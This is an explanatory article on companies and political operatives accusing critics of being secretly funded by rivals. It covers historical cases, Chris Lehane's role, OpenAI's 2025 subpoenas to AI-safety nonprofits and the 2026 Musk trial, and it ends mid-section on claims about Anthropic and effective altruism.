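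According to the memo, rumours about the Whitewater land deal and the death of Vince Foster, a White House lawyer who had killed himself in 1993, started with conservative think tanks and small publications. They then passed through British tabloids and the early internet and reached the large American newspapers, often after someone in Congress took an interest. The memo named Richard Mellon Scaife, an heir to a banking and oil fortune, as a funder, and called him the "Wizard of Oz" behind a "well-financed right-wing conspiracy industry operation". ABC News' *Clinton White House's Conspiracy Theory of Right-Wing Conspiracy Theories* (2014) reproduces the passage.

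The accusation about money was largely right. Scaife paid for what became known as the Arkansas Project, in which The American Spectator hired writers and investigators to look for damaging stories about Clinton. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Arkansas Project* puts the special funding at $2.3 million, on top of $3.2 million that he gave the magazine for other purposes. Greve's newspaper investigation, *Man Behind The Mud Billionaire Digs Deep To Fund Crusades Against Clinton*, put the funding at $1.7 million over four years. Scaife's foundations listed the grants in their reports, but only as support for an unspecified "special project".

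Scaife's funding turned out to be a poor guide to which stories were true. The suggestion that somebody had murdered Foster was false, and repeated official investigations found no wrongdoing by the Clintons in his death. Much of the project's other work was later discredited too. Its most important article relied on Arkansas state troopers, and the reporter who wrote it later apologized to Clinton and said he had always had doubts about them. But the article also mentioned a woman called Paula, and Paula Jones came forward and sued Clinton for sexual harassment. In that lawsuit, lawyers asked him under oath about Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern, and his false answers led to his impeachment.

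Journalists saw this problem when the memo became widely known in January 1997. One asked McCurry about a Newsweek article suggesting that the White House had used similar methods to steer reporters away from the Jones lawsuit, which was about to reach the Supreme Court. McCurry answered that the White House had responded aggressively to false and politically motivated attacks, and was right to do so. He also said that explaining where rumours came from had stopped some journalists from printing errors. He may well have been right, because when news outlets repeat a rumour from one another, it can look as if several sources have confirmed it. A memo about sources can usefully prompt a reporter to check the original evidence, but it does harm if the reporter takes it as a reason not to look.

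Facebook made a weaker accusation in 2018. It had hired Definers Public Affairs, a consulting firm founded by Republican political operatives, whose work included opposition research, or collecting damaging information about an opponent. In November, The New York Times reported that Definers had given journalists a document presenting the financier George Soros as the unacknowledged force behind a broad movement against Facebook. The firm encouraged them to look into his financial ties to members of Freedom from Facebook, a coalition that wanted the government to break up the company.

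Soros had publicly attacked Facebook at Davos earlier in the year, and his Open Society Foundations had given money to some of the coalition's members. But the foundations said they had not funded the coalition or any campaign against Facebook. The main donor was David Magerman, a philanthropist who had worked at a hedge fund and who told Axios he had given the campaign more than $400,000. Definers was right that the coalition had a rich backer most people didn't know about, but wrong to point reporters to Soros.

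The mistake is easy to make with any large foundation. A grant for an organization's work on racial justice, for example, helps keep the organization running and so indirectly supports everything else it does. But that is very different from paying for a campaign or deciding its message. Soros is also a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories, so a story portraying him as a secret organizer was likely to do damage beyond the argument about Facebook.

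Facebook dropped Definers the day after the article appeared. Elliot Schrage, its departing head of communications and policy, took responsibility for hiring the firm. He wrote that the company had wanted to know whether Soros had a financial motive, and that the documents were meant to show that Freedom from Facebook wasn't a spontaneous grassroots movement. Both were reasonable things to look into, but neither would have shown whether Facebook was too large.

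### When a competitor really was paying

Companies do sometimes pay for attacks on a competitor and hide their part in them. *Facebook-Google rivalry intensifies with PR fiasco* (Ortutay, 2011) describes how Facebook secretly hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller in 2011 to interest journalists in a Google feature called Social Circle, which collected information about people's connections on other websites. An employee of the firm emailed Christopher Soghoian, a graduate student and well-known privacy researcher, and invited him to write an article accusing Google of a "sweeping violation of user privacy". Soghoian asked who the client was, and when the firm wouldn't tell him, he published the emails.

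In Yandle's terms, Facebook was the bootlegger and Soghoian was the Baptist it hoped to recruit. He was worth approaching because he was known for defending privacy. If he had agreed, he might have believed every word of the article and never learned that Facebook had wanted it.

Techdirt's *Facebook Caught Hiring PR Firm To Smear And Attack Google* (2011) reports that USA Today, which Burson-Marsteller also approached, investigated the claims about Social Circle and found them largely untrue. People guessed that the client was Microsoft or, less often, Apple, until the journalist Dan Lyons confronted Facebook with evidence and the company admitted hiring the firm. People had correctly inferred from the secrecy that a competitor of Google was paying, but they couldn't tell from it which one.

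Facebook denied intending a smear campaign and said it should have been open about its role. Burson-Marsteller replied that Facebook had asked not to be named. The firm said in a statement that this was against its policies and that it should have declined the work (Olivarez-Giles, 2011, *Burson-Marsteller says it shouldn’t have pitched negative Google stories secretly for Facebook*).

The clearest case of a competitor funding a campaign group involves Oracle, a business software company. In 2016 a Washington nonprofit called the Campaign for Accountability was running the Google Transparency Project, which published research on Google's political influence. The project counted more than 400 White House visits by people connected with Google. The nonprofit didn't disclose its donors. Oracle was then suing Google over the use of its Java software in Android phones, and had asked for about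 $9 billion. That August, Oracle's Ken Glueck confirmed to Fortune that Oracle helped fund the project.

A person who claimed in early 2016 that one of Google's competitors was paying Google's critics might have sounded paranoid but would have been right. Glueck defended the project's work as accurate and based on public records, and the funding doesn't prove him wrong. Anyone could count the visits in the White House visitor logs. It was fair to ask how many of those visits involved lobbying, but that question would have been just as fair whoever funded the project.

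In 2017, the Campaign for Accountability published another report, which listed more than 300 academic papers that it said Google had funded in some way. Google answered that the group refused to name its corporate donors and that the only known one was Oracle. Google also argued that the list was misleading because it counted papers by people whose only connection to the company was through organizations it supported. The claim linking the group to Oracle was true and gave readers a good reason to check the report, but only the argument about the list could show that the report was wrong.

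In 2022 Taylor Lorenz and Drew Harwell of The Washington Post found that Meta, formerly Facebook, was paying the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory to turn public opinion against TikTok, its fastest-growing competitor. They obtained internal emails in which the firm's staff discussed presenting TikTok as the real threat to children and as a danger because of its foreign ownership. Targeted Victory helped place opinion articles and letters in regional newspapers, and readers weren't told that Meta was behind them. It also promoted local news stories about dangerous trends on TikTok. One was a supposed challenge to slap a teacher, which began as a rumour on Facebook and never existed on TikTok.

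Targeted Victory's chief executive said the article mischaracterized its work, and a Meta spokesman said that all platforms, including TikTok, deserved scrutiny. Meta's campaign had spread a false rumour, but it had also drawn attention to a real concern. In December 2022 TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had improperly obtained data about American journalists.

These cases make it reasonable to ask whether a competitor is behind a campaign for an AI law, but they don't show how likely that is. Nobody knows how many covert campaigns stay secret, and a group that is found to have no corporate money seldom makes the news. In all three cases, the proof came from emails or the company's own admission, not from the fact that a competitor would benefit.

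### Chris Lehane's part

Reporters often trace the tactic's use in AI politics to Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. His connection to the 1995 memo is fairly well documented. Government Executive's *White House Sees Conspiracy* (1997) named him as its author while the story was new, and ABC News described him in 2014 as its reported author. McCurry said only that Mark Fabiani, who handled the press for the Counsel's Office on such matters, had given the job to one of his "more junior staffers", a description that fits Lehane. If Lehane wrote the memo, he did so for superiors who approved it, and the press secretary later defended it.

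Lapowsky also credits Lehane with coining the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy", which Hillary Clinton made famous in a 1998 television interview. The memo uses similar language, but because both came from the same White House, the similarity doesn't show who coined the phrase.

Lehane later became Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 presidential campaign and ran a crisis communications firm with Fabiani. In 2012 they published *Masters of Disaster*, a book of rules for damage control, including "respond with overwhelming force". By 2015 he was leading policy at Airbnb, which was fighting limits on short-term rentals in many cities. That year Airbnb spent more than $8 million to defeat a ballot measure in San Francisco.

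Airbnb often pointed out, with good reason, that hotels had an interest in these fights. A hotel workers' union was the main funder of the San Francisco measure. In 2017 The New York Times obtained documents in which the American Hotel and Lodging Association described a national campaign against Airbnb, including lobbying and research. Yet tenants' groups and city officials also worried that landlords were turning apartments into hotels, and the hotels' agreement didn't make that concern less serious. This is probably the precedent closest to Yandle's original story.

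After Airbnb, Lehane moved into cryptocurrency and helped set up Fairshake, the super PAC that Leading the Future later imitated. He advised Altman when OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, joined the company in early 2024, and took over its global policy work that August. Lapowsky reports that Lehane also had input into the creation of Leading the Future.

In a talk at Amherst College, quoted by Lapowsky, Lehane said that a person under attack should make public who is behind the attack, why they are doing it and how they hope to benefit, so that critics have to "pay some type of price". When the interviewer suggested that this meant fighting back and making it hurt, he agreed. McCurry had defended the 1995 memo by saying its purpose was to help reporters check a story. Lehane went further and also described a way to deter people from criticizing.

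The evidence linking the memo to the subpoenas that OpenAI sent to its critics in 2025 is weak. OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, was in charge of them. A friend and former colleague of Lehane did an impression of him threatening to sue every nonprofit with money from "a competing billionaire", but Lehane is not known to have said this. Lapowsky's article appeared in Transformer, whose publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the dispute. The article discloses this funding and prints OpenAI's denials.

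The published accounts don't connect Lehane with Definers, Targeted Victory's campaign, Oracle's donations or Burson-Marsteller's work for Facebook. Several companies and consultants, some of them Republicans, arrived at similar methods without him. A lawyer facing a group of critics would probably think to ask who funded them without a political adviser suggesting it.

Lehane still writes about the hidden origins of criticism. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes his memo on the 2028 presidential election, in which he said OpenAI's analysts had found likely Chinese Communist Party influence operations in the United States. The operations had posted comments and images claiming that building AI facilities was raising household electricity bills. If the analysts are right, voters should know about it. But most people who complain about their bills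 are presumably reacting to the bills themselves, and finding out whether data centres have raised them requires looking at electricity prices.

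## What did OpenAI allege about Musk and Meta, and what did its subpoenas demand?

OpenAI had good reason to think that Musk was working against it. He was suing to stop its restructuring, had offered to buy its assets, and had asked Mark Zuckerberg to join the bid. In 2025 the company used the lawsuit to investigate whether he was also behind the nonprofits that criticized the restructuring, and it subpoenaed at least seven of them. No public evidence so far shows that Musk or Meta paid for those groups' campaigns or directed them.

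### Musk's lawsuit and his bid for OpenAI

Musk and OpenAI disagree about what OpenAI's founders intended. In its timeline, OpenAI (2024) says both sides agreed in 2017 that the organization needed a for-profit arm, but Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive, and OpenAI turned him down. In the lawsuit he filed in 2024, Musk claims that Altman and Brockman betrayed a shared plan to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for the good of humanity, and Altman has answered that Musk wanted to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

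The restructuring also gave outsiders a reason to get involved. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, then said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Many charities and safety groups still doubted that the nonprofit would be independent or get a fair share of the company. They took their objections to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials oversee charities in their states and could have tried to block the plan.

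In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The four-page offer ran until 10 May and became public because OpenAI's lawyers filed it in court (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*). Even if the bid had no chance, it was awkward for OpenAI because it put a high price on assets the company was negotiating over with its own nonprofit.

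A week before the offer, Zuckerberg had texted Musk to offer help with the government cost-cutting project Musk was running for Trump. Musk replied by asking whether Zuckerberg was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg suggested discussing it live, and Musk said he would call the next day. Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*, reported the exchange from court exhibits and added that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent or made a bid.

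OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) called his takeover offer a "fake takeover bid designed to disrupt OpenAI's future" and asked the court to bar him from further unlawful and unfair action. According to a Reuters report carried by CTV News, the countersuit accused Musk of trying to harm the company through the bid, press statements, social media posts and legal claims.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the countersuit go ahead in August 2025, but she split the case in two and decided to try Musk's claims first. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* explains that she did this because the events in the countersuit all happened after the period that Musk was suing over. The split weakened OpenAI's grounds for the subpoenas. Evidence that Musk had secretly set up or paid a hostile nonprofit would have been relevant to a claim that he was running a harassment campaign,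 but much less relevant to the claims going to trial first, which were about what OpenAI's founders had promised one another years earlier.

### How a third-party subpoena works

In an American federal lawsuit, a party's lawyer can subpoena someone outside the case without first asking a judge, even if that person isn't accused of anything. A court can hold someone in contempt for ignoring a subpoena, so recipients usually look for a lawyer even when the subpoena demands far more than it should.

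The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportionate to what the case needs. The lawyer who sends it must also take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden. Courts are often reluctant to make an outsider search for something the other party could supply. For example, former Twitter employees suing over mass layoffs subpoenaed people who had advised Musk on the cuts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware noted that Twitter probably had much of the material and that the employees had not yet tried to get it from the company.

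A recipient can send a written objection, normally within 14 days. This costs relatively little, and the recipient doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. Alternatively, the recipient can ask a judge to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, did this when the plaintiffs in a copyright case against OpenAI wanted him to testify. His *Non-Party B. Mann Motion to Quash or for Protective Order* (2025) argued that testifying would be an undue burden given his personal responsibilities. Mann asked that, if the judge disagreed, the plaintiffs first get what they could from OpenAI.

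Advocacy groups have an additional defence under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of association as well as speech. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights group's membership lists, because exposing members could lead to reprisals and discourage people from joining. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. Both cases involved government demands, but a court order enforcing a private company's subpoena can raise the same concern.

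The most relevant precedent for Encode is probably *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), from the federal appeals court that covers California. Opponents of the state's ban on same-sex marriage wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had promoted it. The court said that a party seeking such messages must show that they are highly relevant, that the request is carefully tailored, and that the information isn't available elsewhere. This test is demanding, but the court was protecting messages among the people who planned the campaign, so Encode's emails to legislators might not have qualified for that protection.

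Subpoena recipients can sometimes withhold some of the documents demanded. When lawyers in a defamation suit against Musk subpoenaed BuzzFeed News, the outlet provided some documents and withheld others on First Amendment and reporter's privilege grounds. The judge upheld its objections, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

### What OpenAI asked for

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025. Later that month, a process server went to Tyler Johnston's home with one 15-page subpoena for him and another for The Midas Project. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, received a subpoena in August, and the institute received one on 2 October. Field counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits. The others were the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign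 group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests from one of the Encode subpoenas. *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post by thezvi that is very critical of the company, reproduces the requests in full. This subpoena was apparently the one addressed to Calvin personally, since its wording distinguishes "You" from Encode.

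| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Connection with the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents about any part Musk played in founding Encode | Clear, for the countersuit |
| 2 | Documents about involvement by Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the case | Clear for Musk, weaker for the others |
| 3 | Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the case | Clear for Musk, weaker for the others |
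| 4 | Documents about gifts, loans or investments from Musk, direct or indirect | Clear, for the countersuit |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Weak |
| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or changes to it | Weak |
| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | None, apart from any role Musk played |
| 8 | Documents about any role Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Clear, for the countersuit |
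| 9 | Documents about Musk's bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI | Clear, for the countersuit |

Most of these requests make sense if OpenAI suspected that Musk was using Encode. It was also reasonable to mention Meta, because Musk had approached Zuckerberg about the bid, and perhaps the Future of Life Institute, because Musk gave it money in its early years. But requests 5, 6 and 7 would have applied equally if Encode had no connection to Musk.

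Request 4 already covered indirect gifts, which weakens the argument OpenAI could make that it needed the full list of funders because a donor who wants to stay hidden will use an intermediary. Request 5 added a way to check Encode's answer instead of trusting it, but would also expose every donor who had nothing to do with Musk.

Request 6 was formally related to the case because Musk's suit was about OpenAI's structure. But OpenAI had its own governance records, and what Encode's staff wrote about the restructuring in 2025 couldn't show what Musk and Altman had agreed a decade earlier. In practice, the request covered Encode's whole campaign on the subject, including its strategy and private discussions with allies.

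The request about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. Musk's lawsuit wasn't about the bill, and legislators were still debating it when the subpoena arrived. OpenAI was trying to change the bill, so Encode's messages would have shown OpenAI how the other side was lobbying and which legislators they were talking to. Calvin said the demand covered private texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that SB 53 was partly a bill to protect whistleblowers. The subpoena could have given OpenAI the messages of anyone who had spoken to Encode in confidence about problems at the company.

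Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language, and that lawyers on each side then negotiate over what to produce. Litigation often does work this way, but that doesn't explain request 7 very well. In request 8, which covered the open letter, OpenAI's lawyers asked only about Musk's involvement. They could have limited request 7, which covered SB 53, in the same way.

OpenAI made similar demands of the other groups. In its subpoena to Johnston, it asked for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and for documents about OpenAI's governance and possible investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. The subpoena didn't mention SB 53. He said that complying would in practice have shown OpenAI everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff, allied organizations, former OpenAI employees and ordinary citizens.

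LASST received requests about SB 1047 and about AB 501, a California bill that might have stopped the restructuring. AB 501 at least concerned the same subject as Musk's lawsuit. The lawsuit's only obvious link to SB 1047 is that Musk had publicly supported the bill, as had many people with no connection to him.

### OpenAI's case for the subpoenas

Calvin described the Encode subpoenas in a series of posts on X on 10 October 2025, eleven days after Newsom signed SB 53. He said he had waited to avoid distracting from the bill. He accused OpenAI of using its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the posts quickly drew attention, including within OpenAI.

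Kwon replied the same day that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file a brief supporting Musk's side and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd for a safety organization to side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He described a subpoena as a routine request for information, not an accusation, and said that if Encode had no relevant documents, it could simply say so.

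Kwon also disputed the impression that OpenAI had sent the police. He said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, and that sheriff's deputies commonly work part-time as process servers. He also said the server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin said the deputy knocked as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. He told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the man and wished him a good night.

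In a later post, Kwon extended the argument to the groups that had filed nothing in the case. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations, some of them new, "ran campaigns backing his opposition to OpenAI's restructure". He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had made a similar case to the San Francisco Standard before Calvin's posts. The Decoder quoted her as saying the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She argued that the main goal was transparency about funding, and her question about the backers' stakes in competitors was part of that argument.

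OpenAI had more reason for suspicion than its critics usually admit. Musk, a very rich opponent, had just tried to recruit another rich competitor, and companies sometimes secretly fund campaigns against their rivals. It seems reasonable to ask a group that had filed a brief in the case whether Musk paid for it. Calvin conceded something close to this, writing that if OpenAI had only sent a subpoena to Encode's office asking about its funders and any contact with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith".

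OpenAI needed little evidence to become suspicious. Kwon treated opposition to the restructuring as a sign of a possible link with Musk, but safety researchers had their own reasons to dislike it. OpenAI had promised that a nonprofit would control its technology for the benefit of humanity, and the researchers feared the change would weaken that promise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies AI alignment at MIT, wrote that scepticism about the change was the majority position in the AI safety community. If he is right, a safety group's opposition is almost no evidence that Musk was paying it.

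The evidence against CANI was weaker still. Its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI suspected a connection with Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The owners were an elderly couple, who told the San Francisco Standard that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, examined Kwon's legal argument in more detail. Encode had filed an amicus brief, in which an outsider offers the court its view, on whether blocking the restructuring would be in the public interest. Filing such a brief doesn't make a group a party to the case, and Page wrote that it is highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing one. Delaware's attorney general had filed one too. Page added that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō hadn't filed briefs. Like Encode, they had all campaigned against the restructuring.

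Page accepted that the countersuit gave OpenAI a right to seek information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, provided its requests were well founded and narrow. He didn't think people have a general right to know who funds their critics. This is a problem for O'Leary's explanation, because even if transparency about donors is good, it isn't by itself a legal reason for a subpoena.

He also said that OpenAI could have learned who funded Encode's work on the case by reading the brief, which included funding information. That argument is less convincing, because such statements normally cover who paid for the brief, and OpenAI wanted to know who supported the organization. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the groups on an open letter against the restructuring, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

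### What the recipients said

All the groups that responded publicly denied that Musk or Meta was behind them. Calvin wrote that Musk didn't fund Encode and wasn't behind SB 53, and that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to him. Johnston said he would have answered a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish". Page said that Encode, LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had all publicly criticized Musk. Johnston's group had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look saintly. Such criticism doesn't rule out funding from Musk, but it makes it seem less likely.

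The subpoenas burdened some recipients more than others. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the period the most stressful of his professional life. Johnston also found a lawyer, who told him that the requests were unreasonable and that he didn't have to hand over everything.

The Midas Project had a longer-lasting problem with insurance. When Johnston tried to buy legal cover after the subpoena, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one said explicitly that it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech." The insurers have not publicly confirmed his account. It is plausible even if OpenAI did not intend this result, because an insurer has little reason to take on a one-person organization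 that a very large company has just subpoenaed.

Johnston also worried about his sources. The Midas Project had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. The group had also organized the open letter to OpenAI, which more than 10,000 people signed, and held private information about some of the signatories. Handing over this information could have exposed people who had trusted the group, and might have made others unwilling to talk to it.

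The San Francisco Foundation saw the subpoena mainly as a distraction. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told NBC News that it came after the foundation led a petition asking California's attorney general to stop the restructuring. She thought OpenAI was trying to find out the foundation's strategy. She complained to Field that journalists were now writing about subpoenas instead of what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets.

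James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who was not involved in the case, found it "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant, since the links were so speculative. He said searching the groups' records and fighting the subpoenas would both be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. He compared OpenAI's approach to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits critical of X, his social network.

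It is harder to know whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Page thought the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and that either way they made criticism more burdensome. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering similar cases. He suggested that OpenAI might simply have hired lawyers who are always aggressive and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure that this was any better.

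Lee's explanation fits OpenAI's statement that its legal team was in charge of the subpoenas. It also fits the broad wording of the requests, which could easily have come from lawyers who wanted to leave nothing out. But it doesn't excuse Kwon for defending the requests as routine in October, when senior people at OpenAI knew what the requests contained and how the recipients had taken them. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups saw Kwon's comments, along with separate accusations that week from David Sacks, as Silicon Valley's latest attempt to intimidate critics.

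OpenAI also complained privately to NBC News that the reporter who wrote about the subpoenas was on a fellowship funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, according to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Tani wrote that the company was frustrated about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself.

### Doubts inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, the most notable critic of the subpoenas, was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, whose job involved keeping the company true to its stated purpose. He shared Calvin's posts and wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the situation didn't seem great.

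Achiam declined to give an opinion on SB 53 and said that Musk was "certainly out to get us". But he objected that OpenAI had plenty of public evidence to use against Musk and should avoid anything that would make it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought power usually went wrong through many small, borderline decisions that nobody challenged.

Achiam compared the episode with a scandal in 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree not to criticize it or risk losing their shares in the company. OpenAI changed that policy after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, spoke out, but it didn't reverse course this time. Achiam called Kokotajlo heroic and said he had been reassured by how quickly the company corrected the earlier mistake.

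Some former insiders agreed with him. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of its safety research but objected to "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. But Richard Ngo, another former employee, thought some of the criticism went too far and called Lee's phrase "scorched earth" extremely hyperbolic.

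Achiam doesn't seem to have lost his job over it. When he testified for OpenAI in May 2026, he was its chief futurist and had a stake in the company worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He testified about a 2018 staff meeting at which he challenged Musk over safety and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's experience suggests that the company tolerated public dissent from somebody senior, but it doesn't show that other employees felt free to speak.

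### What the courts decided

No court appears to have ruled on any of OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits. The closest decision concerned Musk's takeover bid. OpenAI had asked the court to order Meta to hand over documents about the bid and about OpenAI's restructuring. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI, and that its own communications about the restructuring were irrelevant. Musk's lawyers said they had already given OpenAI documents about the bid, and that its "expansive discovery" had no bearing on that phase of the case, TRT World reported.

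The magistrate judge, who handled disputes over evidence, had earlier allowed OpenAI to investigate the bid. In August 2025 he said he was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI wanted. On 29 August he blocked, for the time being, further requests about the bid and about any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg. Koenig (2025) reported the decision in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

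Calvin and others have cited the judge's remark as a rebuke to OpenAI. It was critical, and it affected a subject that the Encode subpoena also covered. But the judge was deciding when OpenAI could pursue Musk and Meta, not whether its requests to nonprofits were improper or whether the nonprofits' donor lists and private messages were protected.

There was probably no ruling on Encode because neither side asked for one. Encode sent OpenAI a written objection explaining why it wouldn't provide private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. To get the documents, OpenAI would have had to go to court and defend the wording of its requests. No judge has confirmed Calvin's claim that OpenAI had no legal right to the information, and OpenAI gave up its chance to disprove it in court.

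OpenAI doesn't seem to have learned much from the subpoenas. Kwon said that Encode's lawyers denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests, and that the deadline for gathering evidence had passed. He wrote that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered". Johnston had also avoided handing over everything by the time he spoke to Field. The refusals are at least as consistent with ordinary legal advice as with the groups having something to hide, since a lawyer would tell almost any advocacy group to object to a demand for all of its donors and internal messages.

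OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the same month Calvin and Johnston spoke out. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally governs the company and holds 26 percent of it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that the foundation and the company have largely overlapping boards. Bell still thought this arrangement left the foundation without real independence.

### The 2026 trial and OpenAI's later claims

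Musk's lawsuit continued after the restructuring, and in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case and sent it to a jury. In March, newly unsealed documents revealed the messages between Musk and Zuckerberg about buying OpenAI.

Those messages are the best public evidence for OpenAI's claim that the two men coordinated. In them, Musk proposed a joint bid and Zuckerberg was willing to discuss it. Musk's lawyers complained that OpenAI also planned to use several other private exchanges, in which he and Zuckerberg discussed his political activity and the lawsuit itself. The lawyers called these exchanges irrelevant and prejudicial. Two competitors discussing a lawsuit against a third does not amount to a joint campaign, but it makes OpenAI's suspicion of Meta look more reasonable than it did in 2025. In the exchanges that became public, neither man mentioned Encode or the other nonprofits.

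On 6 April 2026, three weeks before jury selection, Kwon wrote to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* reports that in the letter Kwon accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding while Musk looked for incriminating information about Altman.

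Kwon relied on a New Yorker article published the same day. It reported that intermediaries connected with Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated dozens of pages of research on Altman, including the personal contact details of his associates and interviews about an alleged sex worker. One intermediary claimed that somebody was tracking Altman's flights and the parties he attended. The letter called the allegations false and wholly unfounded.

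If The New Yorker's report is accurate, people close to Musk were running the kind of hidden campaign OpenAI had suspected, though their target was Altman personally. The passage that Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* quotes doesn't mention Zuckerberg or Meta. The evidence of Zuckerberg's involvement was therefore much weaker than the fairly strong evidence that Musk's associates were investigating Altman. Chris Lehane nevertheless described a coordinated effort by "two of the wealthiest, most powerful people in the world". California's attorney general said only that his office was reviewing the letter. Representatives of Musk and Meta didn't immediately respond to Russell's questions.

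The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict rested on the filing deadline, it didn't settle whether he was right about the restructuring. The claims were about his donations and OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the jury didn't have to decide whether he had coordinated with Zuckerberg or with any of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

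After the verdict, OpenAI updated the statement on its website that accuses Musk of coordinating with Zuckerberg. The statement also says that journalists have reported on a smear campaign led by Musk and his intermediaries, but it doesn't mention Encode, The Midas Project or any other advocacy group.

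## How did Anthropic and effective altruism become the alleged hidden hand?

OpenAI looked for evidence that Musk was behind its critics, but people who claim that such critics work for a rival now more often point to Anthropic. Their claim grew out of an older complaint about effective altruism. The movement's donors, many safety researchers and several of Anthropic's founders have known one another for years. People who suspect a hidden hand can therefore point to real connections, but they have had much more trouble showing that Anthropic uses those connections to direct anyone.

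### Donor-funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for AI advisers across Washington. Much of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays fellows' salaries while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Critics worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also thought strict licensing would protect the leading companies, and Open Philanthropy had ties to two of them. It had given OpenAI a large grant in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario is Anthropic's chief executive. Horizon replied that it didn't place fellows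 to pursue particular policies.

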